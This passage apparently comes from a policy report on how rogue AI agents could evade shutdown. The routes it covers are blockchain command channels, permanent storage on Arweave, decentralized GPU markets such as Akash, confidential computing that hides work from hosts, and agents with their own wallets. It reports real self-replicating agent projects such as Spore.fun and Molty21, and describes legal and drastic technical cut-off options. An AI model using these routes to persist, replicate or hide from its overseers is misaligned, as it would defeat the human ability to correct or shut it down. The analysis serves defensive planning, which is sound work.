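The ruling covers only contracts that nobody controls. Many blockchain projects keep some control over theirs, and the law firm BCLP doubts in *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* that the court's reasoning would protect those contracts. Bloomberg Law warns developers in *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* that making a contract upgradeable may expose it to sanctions. The law could therefore encourage developers to give up control, and then nobody could intervene if a rogue agent started using their contract.

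Sanctions would also be awkward to use against the agent itself. It isn't a national of any country, so OFAC would probably have to show that a foreign person or government had an interest in its money. The tokens in a contract may be easier to act against than the contract itself, since Circle can freeze USDC wherever it is held. Wu and colleagues found that over 94 percent of stablecoin freezes matched no public OFAC listing.

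Prosecutors have meanwhile pursued three of Tornado Cash's developers.

- **Alexey Pertsev:** Dutch police arrested him in August 2022. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced him to 64 months in prison for money laundering.
- **Roman Storm:** A New York jury convicted him in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years. The jurors couldn't agree on the money-laundering and sanctions charges. Prosecutors asked for a retrial on both in October 2026, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*. The judge set it for 26 April 2027, and Storm could face up to 40 years if convicted on both, according to cvj.ch's *Tornado Cash*. He has also asked her to overturn the conviction.
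- **Roman Semenov:** US prosecutors charged him alongside Storm in August 2023. He has not stood trial.

These cases may discourage other programmers from building similar tools, but imprisoning a developer does not affect the contracts. If a rogue agent wrote and released a contract itself, there might be no developer to prosecute.

### Malware that reads its orders from a blockchain

Criminals have used blockchains to direct infected machines to a new command server after defenders seize the old one. Defenders can't suspend a ledger entry as they would a domain name.

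The operators of Glupteba, a botnet of about a million Windows computers, attached encrypted domain names to small Bitcoin transactions. When an infected computer lost contact with its server, it looked for transactions from the operators' Bitcoin addresses, decrypted the latest domain name and connected to it.

In December 2021 Google sued the alleged operators and worked with hosting companies to take down Glupteba's servers. Google later reported that the number of infected computers had fallen by 78 percent. But the security firm Nozomi Networks found a new campaign that had begun in June 2022. The public ledger also helped defenders, because Nozomi could use years of transactions to trace servers the botnet had used.

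A technique called EtherHiding puts malware, or directions to it, in a smart contract. In October 2025 Google reported that North Korean hackers had been using it since February. They posed as recruiters and persuaded software developers to run a small program, which fetched further malware from contracts on BNB Smart Chain and Ethereum. The hackers updated one contract more than 20 times in four months, at an average cost of $1.37 per update. Another group used the technique on hacked websites, and Google found that group's code on about 14,000 web pages.

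Reading a contract is free and creates no transaction, so builders could refuse to include the hackers' updates but couldn't stop victims' computers from reading what was already there. But both hacking groups relied on commercial access providers to read the blockchain. When Google alerted the providers, some acted quickly and others didn't respond.

The hackers kept a key that let them change the data stored in these contracts, so the contracts weren't immutable in the way the Tornado Cash pools are. If police seized the key, they could replace the current instructions with harmless ones. The old version would remain in the ledger's history, but the malware wouldn't read it.

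Criminals kept using blockchains in 2026. In January the security firm Group-IB described DeadLock, ransomware that stored the address of an intermediary server in a smart contract on the Polygon blockchain. The Glassworm botnet used a blockchain as one of its four command channels. Nobody could erase the blockchain entries, so the defenders who disrupted the botnet presumably blocked infected machines from reading them or removed the servers that the entries pointed to.

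| Malware | What the blockchain held | What defenders could still block |
|---|---|---|
| Glupteba | Encrypted domain names | The domains, the servers and the services used to read Bitcoin's ledger |
| EtherHiding | Malware, or directions to it | Access providers, the hacked websites and the program on the victim's computer |
| DeadLock | An intermediary server's address | That server and access providers |
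| Glassworm | Directions to servers | Those servers, access providers and the other three channels |

All four used the blockchain mainly to find or deliver something that then ran elsewhere. A rogue agent could also use it to tell scattered copies where to meet, but defenders could still act against the meeting place. They would have less to act against if the blockchain held the instructions themselves. A copy with its own model could read "stop using this bank account" there and obey without contacting any server.

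### Three kinds of storage network

Storing large files on IPFS, Filecoin or Arweave costs less than storing them on a blockchain such as Ethereum. The three offer quite different guarantees about how long a file will last, though writers often call them all permanent.

IPFS is a way of finding files. An ordinary web address points to a place, such as a company's server, whereas an IPFS address is computed from the file's contents. Any computer that has the file can supply it, and the recipient can check that nobody has altered it. But IPFS doesn't pay anyone to keep a copy. If every computer holding the file deletes it or goes offline, the file can't be retrieved.

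On Filecoin, a customer pays a storage provider to hold a file for a fixed period, and the provider puts up a deposit. The provider must regularly prove that it still has the data, or it loses part of the deposit. When the period ends, the provider can delete the file, so an agent would need money for each renewal.

Arweave charges once and promises to keep the file indefinitely. Most of the fee goes into a fund that pays storage providers over time. The fee covers about 200 years of storage at today's cost. If the cost of storage falls by just 0.5 percent a year, that is enough to pay for ever, because the yearly costs add up to

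c + 0.995c + 0.995²c + … = c ÷ 0.005 = 200c,

where c is the cost of the first year. Storage costs have historically fallen much faster than that. But Arweave holds the fund in its own token, so the promise also depends on the token keeping its value and on people continuing to run the network.

| | What it promises | How a file can disappear | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPFS | To find a file if anyone has it | Nobody keeps a copy | Whoever holds the copies; gateways |
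| Filecoin | Paid copies for a fixed period | The payments stop | Storage providers; gateways |
| Arweave | Permanent copies for one payment | The network fails, or its providers all drop the file | Individual providers; gateways |

Most people reach these networks through gateways, which are ordinary websites that fetch files for visitors. A gateway's operator can block a file, and the main public IPFS gateway has a blocklist. Blocking works well against phishing pages because the victims use ordinary browsers, but an agent could install the network's software and fetch the file directly. Access providers play a similar role on Ethereum, and an agent could bypass them by keeping its own copy of the ledger on a machine with a few terabytes of disk space.

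### The price of keeping a model for ever

A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model copied itself in Palisade's tests. Its weights take up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter.

Ethereum charges about 20,000 gas to store 32 bytes in a contract. The model's weights would fill about 1.69 billion 32-byte slots, which would take roughly 34 trillion gas. The gas limit per block was 30 million when Brownworth and colleagues wrote and had reached 60 million by the end of 2025. At 60 million, storing the model would take 562,500 full blocks, or 78 days in which nobody else could use Ethereum. Doubling the limit again would cut this to 39 days.

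At an assumed price of one billionth of an ether per unit of gas, the bill would be 33,750 ether, or about $84 million if one ether is worth $2,500. The real cost would be far higher, because Ethereum raises its base fee by 12.5 percent after every full block. After 100 full blocks, or 20 minutes, the fee would be about 130,000 times its starting level. Ethereum has cheaper ways to record data, but none makes it a sensible place to store a large model.

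Arweave makes it affordable to store a model permanently. Its price changes with the value of its token, but at an illustrative $10 per gigabyte, storing the same 54-gigabyte model would take a one-time payment of $540. That is less than a month's rent for the single GPU needed to run it. A 1-terabyte model would cost about $10,000.

Permanent storage on Arweave makes little difference for an open-weight model, which is already public. It matters more for a stolen, unpublished model, because the developer could never be sure of removing it. But the developer would have much the same problem if the thief had put the weights on an ordinary file-sharing network.

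Permanent storage may be most useful for an agent's own small files, such as its instructions and memories. At the prices assumed above, 10 kilobytes of text would cost about $16 to store on Ethereum. If defenders removed every running copy, the files would remain, and someone could use them to restart the agent years later.

### A stored agent does nothing

Files in permanent storage do nothing until someone runs them. A smart contract can't start them, because it runs only when a transaction calls it. It also can't open a website or log in to a server by itself.

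A contract couldn't run the model either. Producing each token requires reading all 54 gigabytes of the model, and Ethereum charges about 2,100 gas to read 32 bytes of a contract's stored data for the first time in a transaction. Each token would therefore take about 3.5 trillion gas for the reads alone. Even if the agent had every block to itself, it would wait more than eight days for one token. A blockchain a thousand times faster would still take about 12 minutes. The single gaming card described earlier can produce dozens of tokens a second from a compressed version of the same model.

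Thousands of computers repeat every calculation on a blockchain so that no single one has to be trusted. This makes blockchains hard to censor, but also slow at running AI models. Running a model at a useful speed means giving the work to one machine or a small group of machines, which their owners can switch off.

Decentralized services are therefore already good enough substitutes for storing files, passing messages and holding money. Defenders can make these services less convenient by putting pressure on gateways and access providers, but that is unlikely to stop a capable agent. Blockchains are not yet a good enough substitute for processing, so an agent whose files are stored permanently still has to find someone's GPU, perhaps through a rental market with no central operator.

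## Renting processors without a central provider

Several blockchain projects, including Akash and io.net, run markets where many separate owners rent out their GPUs. An agent might need only a crypto wallet to rent machines there, and no single company would own all of them. But each machine still has an owner, who pays for its electricity and can unplug it.

### How the markets work

CoinClear, an anonymous review site, describes most of Akash's hosts as individuals or small and medium-sized data centres. A rental goes roughly as follows.

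1. The customer posts an order on Akash's blockchain, describing the hardware and the highest acceptable price, and locks up a deposit.
2. Owners of suitable machines bid, and the customer chooses one.
3. The chosen owner's machine runs the customer's software.
4. The blockchain pays the owner from the deposit as time passes. The rental ends if the money runs out.

The blockchain checks the customer's money but not their identity. A customer who pays by card through a website has to give card details, but one who pays from a crypto wallet doesn't have to give a name. The owner of the processors can decline to bid or end a rental. According to Akash Network, customers have paid in USDC as well as in the network's own token, and Circle, which issues USDC, can freeze it.

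io.net also rents out other people's machines, but its own servers assign the jobs and check the hardware. Own Your Mind, another anonymous review site, therefore calls it a centralized marketplace. The company could cut a customer off from every machine at once.

Many ordinary hosting companies also accept crypto, but they are still central providers. Cryptoast's *Bitcoin rend possible la première reproduction d'un agent IA OpenClaw* reports that in February 2026 an agent called Molty21 set up a second agent without human help. Molty21 used bitcoin to rent a server from one company and buy AI credits from another. Either company could have stopped the second agent by closing the account.

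| | Akash | io.net | Hosting company that takes crypto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the machines | Independent data centres and individuals | Independent owners | The company or its supplier |
| Who matches customers to machines | An auction on a blockchain | io.net | The company |
| Who can stop one rental | The machine's owner | The owner or io.net | The company |
| Who can refuse a customer everywhere | Nobody acting alone | io.net | The company |

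### How many copies would fit

Akash is small. Its live data in June 2026 showed 61 providers with 249 GPUs, 119 of them in use, according to indiebuidl's *Akash Network AKT* (2026). AMBCrypto reported 217 GPUs around the same time. Akash Network has claimed more than 1,000, which may include machines that have since left the network. The GPUs range from gaming cards to data-centre models such as the H100.

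According to Javed's *Q1 2026 Report* for Akash (2026), customers had spent $5 million on computing in the network's history. A thousand single-GPU agents would spend that much in three and a half to seven months at the rents assumed earlier.

Akash's revenue, a rough guide to its prices, doesn't suggest that it is much cheaper than the rest of the market, although it advertises savings of 70 to 85 percent compared with one of Amazon's AI services. The network took in about $4,950 a day in May 2026, and about $7,500 a day was expected in June. Divided among 119 GPUs, that is $1.73 to $2.63 an hour each, though some of the money was for machines without GPUs. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $2.35 an hour in March.

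io.net claims 327,000 verified GPUs in more than 138 countries. That figure deserves caution, because investigators found in 2024 that many of its listed GPUs were fake, duplicated or not working, according to CoinClear. The company has fixed some of these problems, but TXID News still calls its usage figures opaque.

The table uses the earlier assumption that a small model needs one GPU and a 1-terabyte model needs 16. The 1 percent row is illustrative.

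| | GPUs | Copies of the small model | Copies of the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akash, idle in June 2026 | 130 | 130 | 8 |
| Akash, all | 249 | 249 | 15 |
| io.net, if 1 percent of its claimed GPUs were available | 3,270 | 3,270 | 204 |
| io.net, all it claims | 327,000 | 327,000 | About 20,400 |

The numbers for the large model are too high, because its 16 GPUs need plenty of memory and fast connections to each other, and Akash's providers have only four GPUs each on average. But one copy of a model can serve many agents. AkashML, a service that runs models on Akash, reached 1.7 billion tokens a day in early 2026. If all of those were output tokens, they would supply about 390 agents at 50 tokens a second each.

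Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s at the end of 2025. Akash's GPUs would provide less than 0.002 percent of that even if they were all H100s. io.net's would provide about 2 percent if it had as many GPUs as it claims and they were all as powerful as H100s, but not all of them are.

Akash is also too small for a large group of agents to go unnoticed. If agents rented all 130 idle GPUs, they would double the number in use. Anyone could see the new rentals on the public ledger and trace the wallets paying for them, but could not see what the machines were running.

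### One large model on many small machines

An agent that can't find 16 GPUs in one place might try to split a large model across machines with many different owners. If it used 40 gaming cards in 40 homes, each token would have to pass through all 40 machines in turn. If each step took 50 milliseconds, mostly because of the distance between homes, a token would take two seconds. A task of 10,000 tokens would then take five and a half hours, compared with just over three minutes at 50 tokens a second.

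Real systems have been slow too. In 2022 the developers of Petals, software for splitting a model across computers on the internet, reported about one token a second from a model with 176 billion parameters. In a recent experiment, Anthropic split a model across 15 cheap Android TV devices, and it ran slowly, according to Playtech's *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă*. Software can speed up such systems by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them together.

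Home computers are also unreliable. If each has a 1 percent chance of dropping out in any hour, all 40 will stay online for a full hour only 67 percent of the time (0.99^40 ≈ 0.67), so the agent would need spare machines ready to take over. Small models avoid both problems because each copy fits on one card, which makes these markets much better suited to them.

### Hiding the work from the machine's owner

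Some processors support confidential computing, which keeps a customer's work secret from the machine's owner. The processor sets aside a protected area and encrypts the memory of the program running there. Hospitals and banks can use this to process private records on rented machines.

The customer can check the protection before sending any secrets, through a process called attestation. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software in the protected area and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's maker, such as Intel or Nvidia. The customer then compares the fingerprint with the expected one and verifies the signature using the maker's certificate.

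If an agent ran this way, the machine's owner couldn't read the agent's instructions, model weights or wallet key. The owner could still see how much power the machine used, how much data it sent and which IP addresses it contacted, and could switch it off at any time. But investigators who copied the machine's memory before the shutdown would get only encrypted data, which wouldn't lead them to other copies of the agent.

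The chip's maker can't switch the machine off. It can revoke the certificate of a chip whose key has leaked, and customers who use attestation would then stop trusting that chip, but the chip would keep working. The maker also normally can't see what a customer is running.

Someone with physical access to the machine may be able to break the protection. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract attestation keys from recent Intel and AMD processors. The machine's owner, working with the police, could in principle use a similar attack against an agent, but few small hosts would have the skill.

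Not all of these markets offer the full protection. Akash acknowledges, in a text reposted in Simplify's *Akash Network*, that its demonstration didn't include attestation, and says that the H100's generation of GPUs can receive protected data at only about 4 gigabytes a second. That speed hardly matters to an agent, because a 54-gigabyte model would still load in 14 seconds and a 1-terabyte model in about four minutes. The unencrypted links between these GPUs are a greater weakness, because they leave a large model spread over several GPUs less well hidden.

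### Agents with their own wallets

Developers have already used confidential computing to give agents control of their own accounts. For an early agent called tee_hee_he, they generated its X login and wallet key inside protected Intel hardware. According to *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), no developer could act as the agent during the run, but a timed release let them recover the credentials.

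Spore.fun, which launched in December 2024, went further by making agents pay for their own hosting. For *Spore in the Wild* (2025), Hu and Rong followed the project for four months and interviewed its developers. Each agent issued a meme coin (a crypto token with no purpose beyond speculation), promoted it on X and used the proceeds to rent confidential machines. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring. If it did not do so in time, the rules required it to shut itself down.

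The first agent had 13 descendants over four further generations. By May 2025 only the first was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet, enough to rent a single GPU for 6.5 to 13 years at the rates assumed earlier. But the money came from speculators, who may not be interested in the next such agent. Automated traders bought up the new coins as soon as they appeared, and the developers had to write new code to protect later generations.

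The agents also remained under human control. The developers had a kill switch, and X could suspend the accounts the agents relied on for publicity. Phala, the company whose team created Spore.fun, says it hosted the agents on its own servers, so it had access to the machines even if no one could reach the wallet keys.

Sigil Wen made bolder claims for his Automaton project of February 2026. He describes an automaton as an agent that improves and copies itself with "no human operator required", and adds that "if it cannot pay, it stops existing". In an interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), he claimed that thousands were already running. They were using up $1,000 of server credits within minutes, which is evidence of spending rather than profit. *Surviving as an AI Agent*, an article written in the name of an agent called Fortune Cat, reports a balance of about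 $7.61 after more than 230 hours.

Wen supplied machines for the project through a service called Conway Cloud, and wrote that he had bought more servers for it. He could therefore shut down any agent running on it. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402* reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected that the supposedly sovereign agents relied on models run by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies could also cut the agents off.

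Smaller projects have mostly ended when the money ran out. *Network Post-Mortem* (thoth, 2026), written as one agent's account of its network, lists five agents, only one of which was known to still be running. It attributes this to their reliance on human operators to pay the bills. Build or Die's *The Graveyard* lists 66 agents that stopped because their deposits ran out or their users ended them. In a Japanese experiment, six agents received $600 each and one was still running five months later, according to Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*. Enterprise DNA warns that one survivor proves little and that the methods haven't been peer reviewed.

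Some agents earn small sums. *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes hiring an agent that was looking for freelance work. The $8 fee would rent a GPU for four to eight hours. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a developer's report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That averages $1.19 an hour, which would roughly cover the rent on a cheap GPU and leave nothing for other expenses. The figure covers only one week and comes from the person who built the agent.

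Qu and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that no fully self-supporting agent existed yet, but they expected one before long. They also thought developers were likely to start with agents that share a wallet with them or pay them a cut. Investigators could trace those payments to a person. A developer who shares the agent's wallet could also withdraw the money to stop it from renting more machines.

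### Many owners to persuade

To remove an agent from Akash completely, defenders might have to persuade 61 owners, which a few people could probably do in a week. If three owners refused and each had the average of four GPUs, agents could keep about 12 copies of a small model running there.

Defenders would need the owners to act together, because an agent could otherwise move from one owner's machine to another's. Copying a 54-gigabyte model takes only about seven minutes at 1 gigabit a second. Owners could share a list of wallets to refuse, but an agent could create new ones for free. They could instead refuse all unidentified customers, though that would drive away some honest ones.

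Owners with idle GPUs also have a financial reason not to cooperate. SemiAnalysis reported in March that GPUs for immediate rental had sold out on the ordinary market, so an ordinary provider could quickly replace a customer it suspended. An Akash owner who suspended a customer might lose about $1,250 a month, at $1.73 an hour, until someone else rented the machine. Still, someone renting out a single gaming card may not think the income is worth the risk of police attention.

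A processor's owner is unlikely to spot a rogue agent without a complaint. According to TokenPost, Akash launched a service in March 2026 for setting up AI agents with one click, so agents are ordinary customers there. If a rogue agent used confidential computing, the owner couldn't inspect it even after a complaint and would have to rely on the complainant's evidence.

Qu and colleagues argue that centralized control "affects prevalence, not existence", meaning it can keep such agents rare but can't rule them out. Akash's size supports this, since it could host a few agents that other suppliers had refused, but not thousands. io.net may have room for thousands, but it is a company that can refuse them.

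Agents would be harder to remove if a market without a central operator became large. Akash has begun testing Homenode, a service that lets people rent out their home GPUs. If it attracted 100,000 owners, defenders could no longer contact each one individually. Removing agents would then be more like cleaning up a botnet, except that the owners would be earning money from the agents on their machines.

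## Who decides, and what mistakes cost

Each owner on Akash can end a rental, but nobody can order all of them to. More generally, many people have some power to cut off a rogue agent, but it appears that no US law in force specifies which of them should decide or how sure they have to be. Past cut-offs of websites and payments show what happens when the decision is wrong or nobody reviews it.

### Who can order a cut-off today

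A provider can usually act fastest, because its terms let it suspend a customer it suspects of abuse. Governments have to rely on powers that lawmakers created for other purposes.

| Who decides | What they can do | The difficulty with a rogue agent |
|---|---|---|
| Provider or registrar | Suspend its own customer | It may not want to |
| US court | Order the seizure of domains, servers or money | Someone has to bring a case, and foreign companies can ignore the order |
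| US Treasury's sanctions office | Block property and forbid dealings with its owner | It has to find a foreign interest in the property |
| US Commerce Department | Restrict exports | Remote use of a model may not be an export |
| US president | Close communications facilities in a war or under threat of one | No president has used this power against the internet |
| European Commission | Ask a developer to withdraw a model, and fine it for refusing | Copies on other companies' machines keep running |

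On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used its export powers to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of so many users, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarizes an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein. The government said a trusted partner had got past one model's safeguards and used the model to make a cyber weapon. Anthropic said the weakness was narrow, already known to regulators and present in competing models. No independent body was responsible for deciding who was right.

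That order stopped a company from serving its own customers, but it would not have affected a copy of a model on someone else's server.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day. The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. It was still in committee in late November.

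Other proposals are no further along. The Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act in September, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. In November three House members outlined a SAFE AI Act with emergency powers against models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that the act's summary doesn't specify what evidence would meet that standard. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a kill-switch requirement about two years ago but ordered a study of one in September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026). The state's recommendations, published in November, include a power to order an immediate shutdown, but the legislature would have to create that power.

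The federal government may have an unpublished plan. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the administration had not released its framework for AI models.

### Four rehearsals at RAND

In 2025 the research organisation RAND tested how American officials might handle a large attack by rogue agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called "Robot Insurgency". Each was a two-hour simulated meeting of the National Security Council's top officials. About a third of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were mostly analysts.

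The meeting opened after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted a forceful response that would also deter it from moving against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue agent was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. A government can't easily mobilize against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess in the first week could rule out the right response later.

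Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have taken over. But the players didn't know which systems they could shut down separately, or how to get the companies that owned them to act. They also wanted communications that the agents couldn't compromise, backups for essential services, a team that could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model, and a private channel to Beijing. The US and China have since begun to set up such a channel.

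Many players in the exercise thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue agent. This was partly because, in the scenario, the agents had spread across the world's networks before anyone identified them. The exercise is better evidence of what officials would lack in a crisis than of how a smaller outbreak would go.

### Four million addresses to stop 18,000

Even a court order can cut off far more people than the judge intended. No-IP, a company in Nevada, gave customers a fixed internet name for a home computer or security camera whose IP address kept changing. Criminals used the service too. In June 2014, Microsoft told a federal judge that about 18,000 No-IP addresses were spreading malware. Without notifying No-IP, it obtained the same kind of order it had used against Waledac.

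On 30 June Microsoft took control of 23 of No-IP's domains. It planned to block the malicious addresses and pass on everyone else's traffic, but its system failed. No-IP said about 4 million addresses belonging to 1.8 million customers stopped working, more than 200 for every malicious address. Microsoft blamed a technical error and said it had restored service the next morning, but No-IP said many customers were still offline.

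No-IP had its domains back by 3 July, and the companies settled on 9 July. Microsoft accepted that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals. No-IP disabled the malicious addresses, which it said it would have done at the start if Microsoft had asked. Still, the security firm Kaspersky estimated that the seizure had disrupted at least a quarter of the sophisticated hacking groups the firm was tracking.

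No-IP's customers and Anthropic's foreign users lost service because those carrying out the orders couldn't separate the intended targets from everyone else. The same could happen if a large cloud company suspended a reseller to stop one agent. A provider that knows its customers can target a suspension more narrowly. That is a reason to check identities even if the checks don't keep agents out.

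### The WikiLeaks blockade

PayPal, Mastercard and Visa needed no court order to stop most donations to WikiLeaks. They cut it off within about ten days after it began publishing secret US diplomatic messages in November 2010. PayPal cited a State Department letter that called WikiLeaks' conduct illegal, but no court had ruled on that. The cutoff had much of the effect of sanctions, though the Treasury said in January 2011 that it didn't have the evidence to put WikiLeaks on its sanctions list.

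WikiLeaks said its donations fell from more than €100,000 a month in 2010 to between €6,000 and €7,000 a month in 2011, though publicity around its releases had probably raised the 2010 figure. In October 2011 it suspended publishing to focus on raising money. But it stayed online and accepted bitcoin, and it later resumed publishing.

A rogue agent could survive a similar loss. WikiLeaks' remaining income was roughly $9,000 a month, which would keep 6 to 12 single-GPU agents running at the rents assumed earlier.

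The courts took much longer to act than the companies had. In July 2011 the Icelandic payment firm Valitor stopped processing card donations that the company DataCell was collecting for WikiLeaks. A Reykjavik court ruled a year later that Valitor had broken its contract, and Iceland's Supreme Court upheld the decision in April 2013. In 2019 a court awarded about $10 million in damages.

In the United States, a customer may have a constitutional claim if an official pressured a company into refusing them service. In 2015 Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, urged Visa and Mastercard to stop processing payments for Backpage, a site that carried advertisements for sex, and both did so within days. A federal appeals court ordered Dart to stop, holding that he had used the threat of official action to suppress speech. Officials may try to persuade a company but may not threaten it,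 and a customer often can't find out whether an official made a threat.

### Identity checks and the right to appeal

Civil-liberties groups worry about similar pressure on AI companies. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that the executive branch can punish a company without published reasons or clear thresholds. It cites a White House official's statement that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that didn't "cooperate". Heath's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that President Trump's June order on AI is an attempt to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Authorities with the power to cut off rogue agents could also use it against customers they find inconvenient, especially if they don't have to show their evidence.

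Requiring every customer to prove their identity has drawbacks even if nobody abuses the power. The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people have no official identification. A dissident may have good reason not to give a passport to a company that her government can pressure. Stored documents also leak. In 2025 the chat service Discord said that intruders at a contractor might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents.

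One reply is that narrow, logged and appealable powers would limit the harm. The provider would suspend a named account or machine, keep its data, record who asked and on what evidence, and tell the customer how to object. The authorities might need to keep a request secret for a few days to avoid alerting other copies of the agent, but could publish it later. Parts of this exist already. The EU's Digital Services Act generally requires a hosting company to give reasons when it suspends a customer for illegal content or for breaking its terms. US copyright law lets a customer contest a removal, and the host then has to restore the material within 14 working days unless the complainant sues. A business that depends on its server would need an answer much sooner.

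An appeal could also replace some of the checks at sign-up. In the earlier example, a detector flagged about 1,000 of a million accounts. If only those customers had to prove who they were, the other 99.9 percent would never have to show a document. A rogue agent could write a convincing appeal but would need a person to appear on its behalf. But the provider could check only customers it had flagged, so an agent that avoided detection might never face the check.

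### How sure is sure enough

Suppose that leaving an agent running for another day would cause H dollars of damage and wrongly suspending an innocent customer would cause C dollars. If p is the chance that the customer really is an agent, suspension does more good than harm on average when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (C + H).

If H is $9,000 and C is $1,000, suspension is justified once the chance passes 10 percent. A flag from the earlier detector has a 1 percent chance of being right, so it would not be enough on its own, but a flag plus a victim's report would be. If the customer is a hospital and C is $900,000, the threshold rises to 99 percent. Keeping the customer's data and restoring service within an hour lower C, so providers can reasonably act on weaker evidence when they can undo a mistake quickly.

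The provider's incentives are different because most of the damage falls on other people. A provider that keeps 10 percent as profit earns $72 a month from a single-GPU customer paying $720. A half-hour review at $40 an hour reduces that profit by $20. If the provider expects to bear only $10 of the damage, it loses money by suspending the customer, even when it is certain the customer is a rogue agent.

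Other pressures can change that calculation. Networks may block a provider's addresses if too many attacks come from them, which hurts its honest customers. US copyright law makes a host liable for ignoring a valid notice, but protects it if it removes material in good faith and follows the procedure for objections. No comparable US law covers reports of rogue agents. If a provider suspends the wrong customer, its contract commonly limits damages to what the customer has recently paid. But a contract can also make a company liable for refusing service, as Valitor's case shows.

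Somebody also has to pay for the staff who read complaints. When US investigators demand a customer's records, federal law generally makes the government reimburse the provider's reasonable costs. Governments could pay for urgent suspensions in the same way, which would help small neoclouds most. They could also make a provider liable for damage that occurs after it ignores a credible report. But a provider might then suspend anyone it received a complaint about, so people who make false reports would have to be liable too.

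Liability is hard to assign because several companies may have contributed to the harm. National Law Review notes that the fault may lie with the model, the application, the host or the customer's settings. It advises companies buying AI agents to settle in the contract who bears the risk and how quickly someone can shut the agent down. Those terms help only while the agent still has an owner who is bound by the contract.

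### If targeted denial fails

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to a data centre that refuses to act. A court order is more realistic but takes time. Even after a cutoff, backup power might keep the machines running, as it did at data centres in two recent grid disconnections. The authorities would also have to know which building to cut off, and an agent able to move elsewhere before the order arrived would escape.

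In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines more drastic measures. He considers three that the United States might try alone at short notice if an AI were spreading worldwide and threatening a catastrophe.

A nuclear weapon detonated high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics. Each detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations. Even then, a building with metal walls and no windows can cut the field strength inside to a tenth, and many data centres may be similarly shielded. The pulses might do more damage to the power grids and communications that people would need to fight the AI than to data centres. Other nuclear powers would probably see the detonations as the start of a war.

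Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the global internet. The first is to make the largest networks stop announcing routes for traffic, but most of those networks are probably outside the US. The second is to disable the 13 root servers at the top of the domain name system. American organisations run most of them, but stored copies of their records would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an agent could use numerical addresses instead. The third is to disconnect the physical links, which include more than 600 active or planned undersea cables and over 1,000 exchange points. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables might disrupt most traffic. None of these methods would remove copies of the agent already running, and people would have to hunt for them without the internet.

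Defenders might release AI programs that copy themselves onto the machines a rogue AI is using and take up the processing power, or "hunter/killer" programs that find the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer considers these relatively more promising but highly speculative. A program under tight human control might lose to an opponent without such limits, while a less restricted one could become a second rogue agent. The defenders' program could openly use whole data centres, which would give it a clear advantage over a rogue AI that had to steal its computing power.

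Vermeer doubts that any of the three would work reliably. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as disconnecting particular networks or data centres, so his doubts don't apply to them. He concludes that governments should plan with their partners before a crisis and focus mainly on preventing one.

Replication is another reason to act early. If the number of copies doubled every two days, one copy would become 32 after ten days and, if the agent could find enough machines, more than 16,000 after four weeks. In the first ten days, defenders could still deal with individual accounts. Their evidence would also be weakest then, so they would sometimes suspend the wrong customer, but providers can restore a suspended account within hours.
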